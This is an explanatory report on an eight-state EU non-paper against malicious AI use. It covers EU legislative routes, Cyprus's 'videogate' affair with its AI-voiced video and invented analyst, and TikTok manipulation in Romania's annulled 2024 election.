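# The November 2026 request by eight EU states for action against malicious AI use

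## What the eight states asked for, and how the EU handles such requests

In November 2026, Cyprus and seven other member states of the European Union (EU) circulated a non-paper on the malicious use of artificial intelligence (AI). Non-papers are informal discussion documents with no legal force that governments use to influence EU policy. The eight states want the EU to supervise online platforms' algorithms more strictly and make them more transparent, to act against the abuse of AI, and to protect people from impersonation. The Digital Services Act of 2022 and the AI Act of 2024 already address some of these issues, so each demand may require either a new rule or stricter enforcement of an existing one.

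### The request

Only the outline of the request is public. No government appears to have published the text, and its title, exact date and addressee are not public either. Cyprus is the only one of the eight states that has been publicly named.

The eight states ask for stricter oversight of platform algorithms and more transparency about them. The most important of these algorithms here are recommender systems, which select and rank what users see on services such as TikTok or YouTube. Stricter oversight would mean that regulators inspect these systems more often or more deeply. More transparency would mean that platforms disclose more about them to regulators, researchers or users, though the outline does not specify which audience the eight have in mind. A government can want stricter oversight without more transparency, since a regulator may examine a system in confidence.

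Abuse of AI is a much broader category, which could include fabricated videos of election candidates, sexual images made without the subject's consent, automated fraud, and networks of fake accounts posting text written by a language model. The possible remedies are just as varied. A ban on certain AI systems applies to developers, a criminal penalty applies to people who misuse lawful systems, and a labelling duty applies to whoever makes or publishes AI-made content.

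Impersonation means posing as a real person or organisation, with or without AI. A fraudster doesn't need AI to copy a minister's photograph onto a fake profile, so a rule aimed only at AI systems would miss part of what the eight states complain about.

The eight states' own explanation of their reasons is not public. The closest substitute is what Cyprus's president, Nikos Christodoulides, told reporters on 13 November 2026 before an informal meeting of EU leaders in Dublin. *Χριστοδουλίδης από Δουβλίνο* (Νικολάου, 2026) reports that he was worried malicious actors would use technology to sway elections in member states, noted that 2027 would be a year of elections in Europe, and counted Cyprus among the vulnerable countries. He mentioned emails that schools had received and incidents in Romania's elections. *Χρειάζεται συντονισμένη απάντηση σε υβριδικές απειλές, λέει ο ΠτΔ στη Σύνοδο ΕΠΚ*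 (Γκιλδάκης, 2026) reports that a day earlier, at a summit that included non-EU countries, he had called for a comprehensive and coordinated response to hybrid threats, which are hostile acts short of open war, such as cyberattacks, sabotage and disinformation. This is one government's account, and the other seven may have had different worries.

Few governments would dispute the eight states' description of the problem. The Council of the EU (2025) had already warned, in a document on democratic resilience, that AI can "severely impact the democratic space, including electoral processes". Anything new in the request would be in the remedies it proposes.

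It is uncertain whether the eight states wrote the paper for the Dublin meeting. The subject and the month both fit. António Costa, who chairs the leaders' meetings, had invited the leaders to discuss AI there (Costa, 2026, *Informal meeting of Heads of State or Government of 13 November 2026*). Cyprus Mail's *EU leaders meet in Dublin for first summit dedicated to artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that this was their first discussion devoted to the subject. But no public source appears to link the paper to that meeting, and one of the many ministers' meetings in Brussels or the leaders' regular December summit would have suited it as well. Christodoulides also said that he had spoken with Italy's prime minister the day before the Dublin meeting, but this is not evidence that Italy signed the paper.

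### The two laws and the two threats

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU regulation on the duties of online platforms. The heaviest duties fall on very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which the European Commission designates by name. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, which are serious risks, for example to elections or fundamental rights, that arise from the design or use of their service. The Commission can fine platforms that fail to do this up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. Michael McGrath, the EU commissioner responsible for democracy and justice, has said that these duties extend to disinformation risks linked to recommender systems, the Cypriot business news site CBN reported.

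The AI Act covers the systems that make content, while the services on which it spreads fall under the DSA. The AI Act bans uses of AI that pose an unacceptable risk to fundamental rights, safety or health, as Σπανού explained in *Νέοι κανόνες για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), and sets safety and transparency duties for others. The transparency rules apply to ordinary users as well as large technology companies, according to Euronews' *Οι νέοι κανόνες διαφάνειας της ΕΕ για την ΑΙ* (2026).

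A deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered image, audio recording or video that falsely appears authentic. The AI Act's definition covers fabricated places and events as well as people. It does not cover text, so an email that a language model writes in a headteacher's name is impersonation but not a deepfake.

Foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI) is the EU's term for coordinated, deceptive attempts by foreign actors to influence public debate. The Council describes it as influence from outside through misleading or deceptive information, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges action to shield young people from growing online disinformation risks* (2026). Whether something counts as FIMI depends on who acts and how. A foreign network that spreads true stories through fake accounts can fall under the term, while a citizen who makes a deepfake of a local politician does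 not. Much FIMI is legal, which limits what police and courts can do about it.

### What a non-paper can do, and who makes EU law

Diplomats use non-papers because they commit nobody. A government can suggest an idea, see who supports it, and drop it without having lost a vote. It sends the document to the Commission, to other governments or to whichever state chairs the ministers' meetings. This does not start a legislative procedure or trigger a vote, and the Commission does not have to reply. Many non-papers become known only because journalists obtain a copy, so it is normal that some details of this one are unknown. A joint non-paper does show the Commission how many governments would support a proposal along these lines from the start, in this case eight.

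The Commission's opinion matters because, under Article 17 of the Treaty on European Union, the EU can adopt a law only if the Commission proposes it, with few exceptions. The Commission's members, one from each state, must act independently of the governments that nominated them. Defenders of its monopoly on proposing laws usually argue that such a body can weigh the interests of all 27 states, and that the monopoly stops a few large states from drafting laws among themselves and presenting them to the rest. The drawback is that neither ministers nor elected members of the European Parliament can put their own bills to a vote.

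Once a proposal exists, the Council and the European Parliament decide on it. In the Council, ministers from the 27 member states vote on behalf of their governments. The Parliament has 720 directly elected members. For most laws, including those on platforms and AI, both must approve the same text. Member states take turns chairing the Council for six months. Cyprus held this presidency in the first half of 2026, and Ireland took over in July.

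The European Council is a separate body from the Council of the EU, despite the similar name. It brings together the heads of state or government, who set political direction but pass no laws. Their written conclusions are not legally binding, but ministers take instructions from the leaders who agree on them. Ministers also prepare these texts. The 13 October agenda in the Council of the EU's *General Affairs Council* (2026) includes a discussion among ministers for European affairs of the draft conclusions for that month's European Council meeting.

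Ministers also adopt political conclusions in their own name. On 19 November 2026 they called on member states and the Commission to strengthen young people's digital, media and AI literacy, The Brussels Times reported. Governments can use a non-paper to seek a sentence in such conclusions, which is a small gain but has the endorsement of other governments.

### From informal paper to binding rule

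Suppose the eight states want a new legal duty for platforms to disclose how their recommender systems rank political content. Their request would have to go through roughly these steps.

1. The eight look for allies. The Irish presidency, or the Lithuanian one that follows in January 2027, puts the subject before a working group of diplomats or a meeting of ministers. If enough governments agree, the Council or the European Council invites the Commission to act.
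2. The Commission decides whether it wants to. If so, it normally consults the public, compares the costs and effects of several options in an impact assessment, and adopts a proposal.
3. Diplomats from all 27 states work through the proposal in the Council, article by article. A committee of the Parliament does the same, and each side settles its position.
4. Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council, with the Commission at the table, bargain over a common text in closed meetings known as trilogues.
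5. The Parliament and the Council each vote on the result. If they cannot agree, a second reading follows, and after that a conciliation committee with a deadline.
6. The EU publishes the law in its Official Journal. A regulation then binds companies directly from the dates it sets, though member states may still have to appoint authorities and fix penalties.

Sponsors can lose control of their idea at the third step, as happened recently with the AI omnibus, a Commission proposal to revise the AI Act. Cyprus, as president of the Council, drafted a first compromise at the end of January 2026. Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI* reported that by 11 February the national delegations had answered with 226 pages of comments and amendments, many of which pulled the text further from the Commission's version. However, until the final stage, conciliation, the Council generally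 needs unanimity to make a change the Commission objects to. Even a large majority of governments would therefore find it hard to insert a disclosure duty that the Commission opposes.

The last step can also be slow. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and two years later Cyprus was still consulting the public on a bill to set up its national framework for applying the act, according to Σπανού.

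A new EU law takes years to go from proposal to application. The Commission proposed the DSA in December 2020, and it applied in full from February 2024, 38 months later. The AI Act's first bans applied almost four years after the Act was proposed. At the DSA's pace, a law proposed on the day of the Dublin meeting would apply in full in January 2030, long after the 2027 elections that Christodoulides had in mind. Amendments to an existing law can go faster, because the institutions and most of the definitions are already in place.

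### What eight states can and cannot do by vote

The Council decides most laws by qualified majority, which requires votes in favour from at least 55% of the member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The first condition means 15 of the 27 states, so the eight would need at least seven others to vote with them.

Eight states can block a law only if they hold more than 35% of the EU's population, or roughly 157.5 million of its approximately 450 million inhabitants. If the other 19 states all vote for the law, they meet the first condition, because they make up 70% of the 27 members, but they would then fall short of the 65% of the population they also need. A blocking group that relies on population must also contain at least four states, and eight is enough. The names of the other seven states are not public, so the table uses three imaginary groups to show the range,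 not to guess who signed.

| Imaginary group of eight | Population, approx. | Share of EU | Qualified majority? | Blocking minority? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyprus and the seven other least populous states | 14 million | 3% | No | No |
| Cyprus, Germany and the six least populous of the rest | 94 million | 21% | No | No |
| Cyprus and the seven most populous states | 335 million | 74% | No | Yes |

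The second group shows that even the most populous member state helps little if the others in the group are small. The third group has enough people for a qualified majority but cannot pass a law because it is seven states short. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against, since only votes in favour count towards the two thresholds.

A blocking minority would in any case be of limited use to governments that want the EU to do more, because it could stop a proposal to weaken the DSA or the AI Act but could not get stronger rules adopted.

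At an earlier stage, the Council can, by a simple majority of 14 states, formally ask the Commission for a proposal. The Commission may decline but must give its reasons. As a last resort, at least nine states can apply to go ahead among themselves under a procedure called enhanced cooperation. The group is one state short, and the treaties forbid such cooperation from undermining the single market, which is a serious obstacle for rules on platforms that operate across it.

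The only threshold the eight states might already meet is in criminal law, where a quarter of the member states, or at least seven of the 27, can propose a draft law without waiting for the Commission. In principle, the eight could propose common offences for some kinds of computer crime, which might cover certain abuses of AI. Special arrangements for Denmark and Ireland in this field could affect the count, and the power does not extend to supervising recommender systems.

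### Shorter routes

The EU could meet the demands in several ways without a new law. One is for the Commission to issue guidelines on existing duties. Article 35 of the DSA obliges very large platforms to reduce the systemic risks they have identified, and the Commission may set out what it regards as good practice for a particular risk. It must consult the public first, but it needs no vote in the Council or the Parliament. It published guidelines on elections in 2024, and on 10 November 2026, three days before the Dublin meeting, it opened a consultation on an update that concentrates on generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU push targets AI-fuelled threats to election integrity* (2026). This is the most convenient option for governments worried about 2027, because they can submit their demands while the draft is open for comment. However, guidelines do not bind platforms,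 which may choose other measures if they can show that these also meet their duty under the DSA.

Enforcement is a stronger tool. When the Commission suspects a breach of the DSA, it can open proceedings, demand internal documents and issue preliminary findings, a formal statement of what it believes the platform did wrong. The platform may reply or offer changes before the Commission decides on a fine. EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026) noted that by mid-November 2026 the Commission had reached the preliminary findings stage over TikTok's "For You" feed. A final decision in such a case could change a recommender system sooner than a new law could, but it would bind only the company concerned, which could challenge it in court.

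Existing bans also have to be enforced. On 3 December 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technological sovereignty, committed the Commission to effectively applying the ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, as Πιτσιλλούδης reported in *Μέτρα κατά διαδικτυακής βίας μέσω ΤΝ παρουσίασε η Βίρκουνεν στο ΕΚ* (2026). According to CBN, McGrath pointed to another existing rule, the EU's regulation on political advertising, which restricts advertisements from sponsors outside the EU in the three months before an election or referendum. These restrictions address foreign interference through paid messages, but they don't cover fake videos that ordinary users share without being paid.

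Where a gap needs legislation, the eight can try to add their demand to an existing proposal, such as the Commission's proposal for a Digital Fairness Act, an online consumer-protection law that EU DisinfoLab's November survey also mentions. They would still need a majority for their amendment, but they would avoid the slow process of persuading the Commission to propose a new law. Governments can also act at home. The same survey mentions an €805 million fine on Meta in Italy and Spanish prosecutors who took TikTok to court over child safety.

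These routes serve some of the three demands better than others. The Commission can do a lot about recommender systems under the DSA, and something about the abuse of AI under the AI Act. Impersonation is harder to address because, although platforms must act on illegal content once someone notifies them of it, whether a copy of a person's face or voice is illegal still depends largely on national law.

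## Cyprus: a damaging anonymous video and the 2028 presidential election

Ten months before the non-paper, an anonymous video accused the Cypriot president's circle of corruption, and one of his closest aides resigned. Cypriots call the affair videogate. *Γιατί οι Προεδρικές του 2028 είναι ευάλωτες στα deepfakes* (Πιμπίσιης, 2026), an article in the newspaper Phileleftheros, links the non-paper to Cyprus's worries about foreign manipulation before its presidential election in February 2028, and describes the video as a first taste of what voters may face. However, the people on screen were real, so the video is an awkward example of AI abuse.

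### The video and the resignations

An account on X named Emily Thompson posted the eight-minute video on 8 January 2026, the day after Cyprus formally opened its presidency of the Council. According to Politis' *Videogate Probe* (2026), the video combined narration in an AI voice with secretly recorded conversations between supposed investors and Charalambos Charalambous, the director of the president's office; Giorgos Lakkotrypis, a former energy minister; and Giorgos Chrysochou, the chief executive of the construction and energy group Cyfield.

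The narrator alleged that businesspeople could pay for access to the government. iefimerida's *Cyprus Investigates 'Presidential Bribes' Video as Russian-Style Hybrid Attack* summarised the video's claim that Christodoulides had used undeclared cash from investors to get round the spending limits in his 2023 election campaign. A social fund associated with his wife, Philippa Karsera, also featured prominently in the video. All three men denied wrongdoing. According to Cyprus Insider's *Cyprus Intelligence Links Alleged Corruption Video to Russian Disinformation Campaign*, Lakkotrypis gave the police his correspondence with the supposed investors, who had presented him with a fictitious €150 million energy investment from a Dutch fund.

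Within hours the video had moved from X to television and news sites. *The #videogate incident* (2026), a study by the Mediterranean fact-checking network MedDMO, found that mainstream media had spread the video before anyone verified it. Cyprus has about 1.2 million people and a small number of outlets with broad reach, so a story that a few newsrooms pick up soon reaches most of the country.

Charalambous, the president's brother-in-law, resigned four days after the video appeared. Karsera stepped down as head of the fund, which the authorities later wound up. The attorney general appointed Andreas Paschalides, a former Supreme Court judge, as independent criminal investigator. On 10 April Politis reported that Black Cube, a private intelligence company founded by former members of Israeli intelligence units, had made the video. The company confirmed its role the same day and said it was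 proud to have exposed corruption by Cyfield.

Paschalides announced his conclusions on 20 July. He called the video a form of hybrid attack on the Cypriot state and found no breach of the Criminal Code by the Cypriots in it. He had not identified Black Cube's client, and the attorney general extended his mandate to 31 December 2026 so he could keep looking.

### Whether the footage was real

According to early rumours, AI had generated the whole video. Fact Check Cyprus, the Cypriot member of the fact-checking network, ran it through two detection tools, Hive Moderation and InVID-WeVerify. The tools gave a low probability of AI manipulation for the scenes with the three Cypriots and a high probability that the narrator's voice was cloned. The makers had distorted the investors' voices so heavily that nobody could check them. Detection tools only estimate probabilities. The fact-checkers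 also did not have the original recording, so they could not tell what the makers had cut out.

Paschalides later obtained about 26 hours of original footage. He judged it genuine, but said that the eight-minute version was "not authentic since it was edited", Reuters reported. Black Cube replied that the Cypriot authorities had verified its evidence. This does not contradict Paschalides, because the company was referring to the original footage.

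The two sides still disagree about whether the cuts changed the meaning. Lakkotrypis and Chrysochou say that the video took their words out of context. Black Cube's lawyer, Antonis Demetriou, denied this in Kathimerini's *«Το girlfriend αφορούσε τον Γιώργο Παπαναστασίου»* (2026). Even counting its narration, the video is only about half of one per cent as long as the recordings, so the selection could easily be misleading. Only someone who has seen the rest of the recordings can tell whether it is.

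A rule against deepfakes would have done little here, because the damage came from what real people said on camera. Such a rule might have required a label on the narrator's voice.

### The invented analyst

Emily Thompson does not seem to exist. MedDMO found dozens of opinion articles under that name in several conservative-leaning online publications, but no matching real person. The author photograph showed strong signs of being AI-generated. The study calls the account a "groomed sockpuppet", a fake identity that its operators build up over years before using it for a particular operation. A long record of ordinary articles makes such an account look more trustworthy than a new one. The fact-checkers thought a group might be running the account but could not prove it. Black Cube's admission explains who produced the video, but it is less clear who maintained the persona in earlier years.

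This was deception about identity but not impersonation. A law giving people rights over their own face and voice would have helped nobody, because there was no real Emily Thompson to bring a claim. The DSA is more relevant, because it requires very large platforms to consider inauthentic use of their services when they assess systemic risks. MedDMO wants continuous monitoring of how accounts behave and more cooperation between platforms. Emily Thompson would have been a difficult case for such monitoring, because she did little for years except publish opinions, and many people have good reasons to write under a false name.

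### Whether a foreign state was behind it

Russia was suspected at once. Newsday reported on an official analysis that compared the video to "kompromat", the compromising material that Soviet and later Russian services used against opponents, but accepted that "another actor using a similar methodology" might be responsible. European Interest's *Cyprus says it is a victim of a Russian disinformation attack* pointed to a possible motive: Christodoulides had moved Cyprus from a Kremlin-friendly position to a pro-Western one, and Ukraine's president had attended the opening of the Cypriot presidency. Others also had reasons to embarrass the government, however, so this motive is weak evidence of Russian involvement.

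Paschalides gave three main grounds for his own conclusion. The makers released the video just as the presidency began. The way they posted it resembled a campaign against EU states that a country he did not name had started in 2021. Finally, the supposed investors told different people different stories that did not fit Black Cube's explanation of what its client wanted.

The timing is suggestive, but a commercial client who wanted attention could have chosen the same week. Methods are easy to copy, and Paschalides himself did not rule out "another country hostile to Cyprus". The third ground is stronger, because if Cyfield was the only target, it is hard to see why the agents also recorded current and former politicians. But Black Cube's agents reportedly specialise in elaborate cover stories, so their using several does not point to a state.

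In Politis' *Videogate Probe Split Over Black Cube's Motive*, Demetriou called the hybrid-attack finding premature and said that Black Cube does not work for governments. The article suggests that, if this is true, the client may have been a foreign company seeking business in Cyfield's sectors. Demetriou told the Cyprus News Agency that Black Cube would help the investigation only if its client remained anonymous, which makes its denial hard to test. The firm's work could still be political even though it is privately owned. In March 2026 Slovenia's intelligence service reported foreign interference in a parliamentary election, and a Slovenian government statement referred to evidence that allegedly implicated Black Cube.

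A foreign company used false identities to deceive Cypriot officials and the public. It is still unknown whether a foreign state ordered the operation.

### The dispute over the label

The presidency rejected the allegations and spoke of hybrid interference from the start. Its opponents thought this description helped it avoid the allegations. When Paschalides adopted the same description in July, the communist party AKEL and the centrist party ALMA called his findings a whitewash. Κυπριανού (2026), in *Videogate*, wrote that the report had "cleared" those involved without convincing anyone. Kathimerini's Cypriot edition complained that the 1,400-word announcement of the conclusions lacked the necessary evidence, and its headline presented the "hybrid attack" as the way the affair got off lightly.

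The critics could also cite the investigator's own findings. Three Cypriots had signed agreements with the supposed investors, and two of them had gained financially. According to Politis' *Videogate Report Clears Figures, Raises Questions*, one of the two did not appear in the short video. Paschalides dismissed many of the recorded statements as boasts meant to bring in money, but only one person agreed to explain their remarks to investigators. Paschalides also expressed reservations about possible breaches of a separate anti-corruption law. Critics asked why he had not looked further into trading in influence, the offence of selling one's supposed sway over officials.

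Both sides may be partly right. A hostile operation can use true material and expose misconduct that the public has a right to know about. Who made the video and why is a separate question from whether the president's associates did anything wrong. A government that responds to accusations of wrongdoing by talking about the video's origins will find it hard to persuade people, especially when the accusations concern its own head.

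To obtain the full recordings, the attorney general granted immunity to those involved in producing and publishing the video, including associates and employees of the clients. Prosecutors may therefore be unable to charge some of the people responsible, even if Paschalides finds out who paid for it.

### Cyprus's work as Council president

Cyprus was already treating deepfakes as a security problem in the Council while the affair unfolded at home. At the start of 2026, it planned talks on their use in cyberattacks and disinformation, first among national experts and then among ministers, according to CADE's *EU member states move toward coordinated talks on deepfakes*. The experts were to examine whether existing EU rules on cybersecurity and the media were sufficient. Cyprus also scheduled discussions of the European Democracy Shield, a set of measures against foreign interference that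 the Commission had presented in November 2025. One of them, a European Centre for Democratic Resilience, started work in February.

Cyprus also brought EU ministers and a British minister together in Nicosia to discuss FIMI. Politis' *EU Ministers Gather in Nicosia to Discuss Budget, Enlargement and Disinformation* reported that they agreed the misuse of AI made a coordinated response more necessary. On 17 June Marilena Raouna, the Cypriot deputy minister for European affairs, told the European Parliament that the EU had to move from reacting to hybrid threats to preventing them. According to Kiprinform's *EU must shift to preventing hybrid threats, Cyprus minister tells European Parliament* (2026), she mentioned the EU's hybrid rapid response teams, groups of experts that member states can request.

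Most of this was discussion and coordination. The Cypriot presidency did help secure a binding ban on AI systems that make sexual deepfakes, but it does not cover political deepfakes.

### The 2028 election

Christodoulides returned to the subject in Dublin on 12 November. Phileleftheros reported that he called for stronger EU supervision of platforms and technology companies, more transparency, and safeguards against the malicious use of AI. These proposals are close to the non-paper's first two demands. He also wanted targeted sanctions on those responsible for hybrid attacks.

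The next day, reporters asked Christodoulides about Cyprus's own presidential election. He proposed informing the public and creating a framework to prevent such incidents as far as possible, according to SigmaLive's *Μήνυμα Χριστοδουλίδη για AI και εκλογές στην Ευρώπη* (2026). He also insisted on balancing these measures with the economic use of AI. He said that technology accounts for about 15% of Cyprus's economic output and that the government had adopted its first AI strategy, for 2026 to 2032, a few days earlier.

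Time is the main difficulty. If no candidate wins more than half of the votes in the first round of a Cypriot presidential election, a second round follows a week later. A second round is likely in 2028, since Politis' *Presidentials 2028* counts seven or eight possible candidacies, including Christodoulides' if he seeks a second term. Paschalides published his conclusion 193 days after the video appeared. That is the six months Πιμπίσιης mentions, and more than 27 times the interval between the rounds.

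The comparison is a little unfair, because voters can disregard a fake video once they know it is fake, and establishing that can take much less time than finding out who commissioned it. Fact Check Cyprus had already investigated the Emily Thompson account when Politis' *Anatomy of a Dubious 'X' Account* appeared five days after the video. But even five days is most of the week between the rounds of voting, and a correction would still have to reach the people who had seen the fake.

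Several Cypriot bodies could do part of the work.

| Body | What it could do about a fake video | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Police | Trace the account and investigate possible offences | Criminal inquiries often outlast a campaign |
| Attorney general | Appoint an investigator and decide on prosecutions | Acts on evidence that others must first collect |
| Radio Television Authority, the national coordinator for the DSA | Receive complaints about platforms and pass them on | The Commission and the platform's home state supervise the largest services |
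| Data protection commissioner | Examine the unlawful use of a person's image or voice | Has no general responsibility for false political content |
| Fact Check Cyprus | Analyse the video and publish the result | Cannot order a platform or a campaign to do anything |

Enforcement was slow after the May 2026 parliamentary election. Police received 127 complaints about paid advertisements and unpaid posts that appeared when campaigning was prohibited. They began questioning 27 people only in September, according to Cyprus Mail's *Police question 27 over election-day social media posts* (2026). Cyprus Mail's *24 election complaints under investigation* (2026) reported that in June the data protection commissioner was still investigating 24 complaints against candidates and parties, most about unsolicited phone contact.

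Anonymous advertising was another weakness. MedDMO's *Anonymous third-party paid political advertising in the Cyprus 2026 parliamentary elections* documented five operations that together ran more than 450 political advertisements in the last weeks of the campaign. Anonymous sponsors could reach voters even though EU rules are meant to show people who paid for a political advertisement and how much, as McGrath explained during a visit to Cyprus that CBN covered.

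Members of parliament have discussed the legal gaps. Fast Forward's *AI Could Distort Cyprus Elections, MPs Warn* reports that Vasiliki Triga, a scholar of political communication, told a committee hearing that the law should be updated to deal with AI. But new offences alone would not produce a quick response during a campaign. Πιμπίσιης identifies a more practical gap: no Cypriot body is responsible for countering such attacks and informing citizens during a campaign. France and Sweden have set up permanent services for this work.

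Cyprus could set up a small unit before February 2028 by drawing staff from existing authorities and agreeing on platform contacts in advance. Making the unit credible would be harder. In January 2026 the presidency was both the target of the video and the first to call it hybrid interference. If Christodoulides runs again, voters may distrust a warning from any office that answers to him, so the unit would need independent leadership and a duty to publish its evidence.

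## Platform algorithms: TikTok and Romania's annulled election

In Dublin, Christodoulides mentioned Romania's elections as an example of what worried him. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election in December 2024 because it concluded that undeclared money and manipulated social media feeds had helped one candidate. The DSA already applied in full by then, so the case is a good test of the eight states' first demand, which is for stricter oversight and greater transparency of platform algorithms.

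### The election and its annulment

Romanians voted in the first round of the presidential election on 24 November 2024. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, came first with almost 23% of the vote, although polls had earlier put him at about 5%, according to International IDEA's *Presidential Elections, 4 and 18 May 2025*. Elena Lasconi, of the centre-right opposition, came second with 19.18%, and Marcel Ciolacu, the Social Democratic prime minister, came third with 19.15%. Lasconi beat Ciolacu by about 2,700 votes out of more than nine million, and only the top two candidates qualified for the second round.

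The court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later President Klaus Iohannis declassified notes from the intelligence services and the interior ministry. On 6 December the court reopened the case on its own initiative and unanimously annulled the whole election, two days before the second round and after Romanians abroad had begun to vote. Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn't* (2024) called the ruling unprecedented in European constitutional history and asked what had changed in four days. Ciolacu, who had narrowly missed the second round, called the annulment the only correct solution, European Interest reported.

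The notes described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became more active two weeks before the vote, according to the investigative outlet VSquare. Each account had its own IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. This made it harder to recognise the accounts as a botnet, a group of automated accounts under common control. The operators also reactivated 797 dormant accounts.

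Besides fake accounts, the campaign involved real supporters who coordinated on Telegram and Discord, and paid influencers who spread the content further, VSquare reported. Georgescu had declared a campaign budget of zero, but investigators regard Bogdan Peșchir as one of the main sponsors, and prosecutors have charged him with 265 counts of voter bribery totalling $879,000.

The court found that this declaration contradicted the intelligence notes, according to Dobrescu's *Annulment of the electoral process* (2025). It also objected to campaign material without the labels that Romanian law requires, and to the misuse of platform algorithms to promote one candidate aggressively. OSW's *Romania* (2024) reports that the judges mentioned AI too. But most of the tactics in the notes relied more on people, money and fake accounts than on AI.

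### What later inquiries found

Later inquiries strengthened the evidence that someone ran a covert campaign. They did not establish that it decided the vote.

In September 2025 Romania's prosecutor general, Alex Florența, said Russia had influenced the cancelled 2024 presidential election through a large-scale hybrid war, according to Romania Insider's *Romania’s cancelled 2024 presidential elections influenced by Russia, general prosecutor says* (2025). His office's report, as summarised by Green European Journal, alleges that companies including AdNow and MGID built a network of fake social media pages, AI-generated content and cloned news sites. The network allegedly included more than 2,000 Facebook pages. It first looked for receptive audiences and spread anti-government material, then switched to supporting Georgescu closer to polling day.

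TikTok's own statements complicate this account. In February 2026 the Republican-led US House Judiciary Committee published a report based on internal company documents it had subpoenaed. TikTok had told the Commission and the Romanian authorities that it had "not found, nor been presented with, any evidence" of the network of 25,000 accounts, according to bne IntelliNews' *US Republicans accuse European Commission of election interference*. But TikTok also reported a network of 27,217 accounts that had used fake engagement to promote Georgescu and the far-right party AUR, as Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026) noted.

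Both statements can be true. A network can promote a candidate without belonging to his campaign, because companies that sell fake likes and followers rent the same accounts to many customers. TikTok has an interest in playing down manipulation of its service, and the committee's majority opposes the DSA. Outsiders cannot check either version, and *The Great Data Standoff* (Goanta, Zannettou and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that the intelligence services have not made clear how they investigated the platform.

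Who paid for the operation is also disputed. Brussels Signal (2026) cites later reporting that a rival Romanian party had funded it. That might explain one part of the operation, the undisclosed campaign mentioned by Goanta and colleagues in which influencers promoted an ideal candidate without naming anyone. It would not explain the fake accounts or the cloned news sites.

The case for annulment is weakest on whether the campaign changed the result. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, concluded in early 2025 that courts should annul an election only if irregularities demonstrably affected the outcome. It added that this is especially hard to show for online campaigning. According to Green European Journal, neither the court nor the prosecutors showed how the campaign had changed votes, or why a milder measure would not have been enough.

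Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of Ciolacu, so the campaign would have had to win him roughly a sixth of his votes to be the reason he reached the second round. But a shift of fewer than 3,000 votes could have changed his opponent, so even a campaign with a small effect could have altered the second round. Many Romanians also had domestic reasons to vote against the established parties, and Lasconi had campaigned against those parties too.

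Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest, won the rerun in May 2025, from which the authorities had barred Georgescu. Dan promised a detailed report on the annulment but had not published it by late November 2026. AUR presented its own 432-page report on 23 November, and Dan responded the next morning (Coșlea, 2026, *Replica lui Nicușor Dan la raportul AUR privind anularea alegerilor prezidențiale*). Prosecutors had opened a criminal file in July after receiving 600 complaints about the annulment (Marin, 2026, *Parchetul General confirmă că a deschis un dosar penal*). They are investigating the events and are not yet targeting a suspect.

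On 27 November Dan said that the court had annulled the election because of undeclared campaign spending, not Russian influence (Popescu, 2026, *Nicușor Dan*). He had earlier said that Georgescu had "without a doubt" benefited from infrastructure created by Russia. Later the same day he clarified that the ruling did not rest directly on Russian interference, but that this did not rule out attempts to interfere (Popescu, 2026, *Nicușor Dan revine „cu clarificări*). Dobrescu's summary of the ruling partly supports him, since it names no foreign state, but it gives the misuse of algorithms as a reason alongside campaign spending.

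This matters for the eight states' demand because a regulator that inspects TikTok's algorithm may notice a sudden wave of suspicious likes but will not learn from the algorithm who paid an influencer in cash. Romania's electoral authority was better placed to question a leading candidate who reported spending nothing.

### How a feed ranks posts, and how fake accounts exploit it

A recommender system first narrows the available posts down to a few hundred or thousand candidates. A statistical model then estimates how likely the user is to watch each one to the end, like it, comment on it or share it. For each post, the system multiplies these probabilities by weights that reflect how much the platform values each action, then adds up the results. It shows the user the posts with the highest scores and uses their reactions to make its next predictions.

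*AutoLike* (2025) describes an analysis which found that TikTok personalised between 30% and 50% of the videos it delivered, and that likes and follows had the strongest influence. Viewing time also matters, but the system doesn't register why someone kept watching, so a user who watches a video twice out of disgust may get more like it.

An imaginary platform gives a weight of 1 to finishing a video, 5 to liking it and 10 to sharing it. It shows videos A and B to 1,000 real users each and uses the observed rate of each action as its prediction. Someone then directs 200 fake accounts to finish, like and share video A.

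| Video | Finish | Like | Share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, real users only | 40% | 4% | 1% | 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.70 |
| B, real users only | 30% | 8% | 2% | 0.30 + 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.90 |
| A, with 200 fake accounts | 50% | 20% | 17.5% | 0.50 + 1.00 + 1.75 = 3.25 |

B ranks above A without the fake accounts, even though fewer people finish B. The fake accounts more than quadruple A's score, so the platform shows A to many more people. Real platforms make separate predictions for different users and try to discount suspicious activity, so the effect is smaller and harder to predict. But they have the same basic weakness, because they treat engagement as evidence of what people want, and people can buy engagement.

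The tactic is more effective on a new video, which has so few reactions that a small number of fake ones can change its score a lot. Once the platform shows the video widely, real users add their own likes and comments, which remain even if the platform later deletes the fake accounts. Goanta and colleagues describe this sequence in Romania, where organic engagement followed artificial engagement. The activity also triggered TikTok's search suggestions, which sent more users to material about Georgescu. Some supporters used livestream gifts, virtual presents that viewers buy with real money, to boost political content.

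To find fake networks, platforms look for patterns that real users rarely produce. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) describes a cluster of accounts that posted identical content for one presidential candidate within five-minute intervals. All of them linked to the same website, and none used hashtags, perhaps to avoid moderation. Operators who vary the text, timing and IP addresses are much harder to find. Real supporters who agree on Telegram to like the same video may also look much like a fake network.

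Fake engagement on a candidate's videos may come from someone other than the candidate. During the 2025 rerun, videos by Victor Ponta, a former prime minister, had only a few thousand views but nearly 90,000 likes. His team complained, and TikTok reportedly removed more than 16,000 fake followers, according to EDMO (2025), the European network of fact-checkers and researchers. Dan's campaign had reported a similar attack. An opponent might do this to make a candidate look dishonest or to trigger a platform's penalties.

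### What audits of election feeds can show

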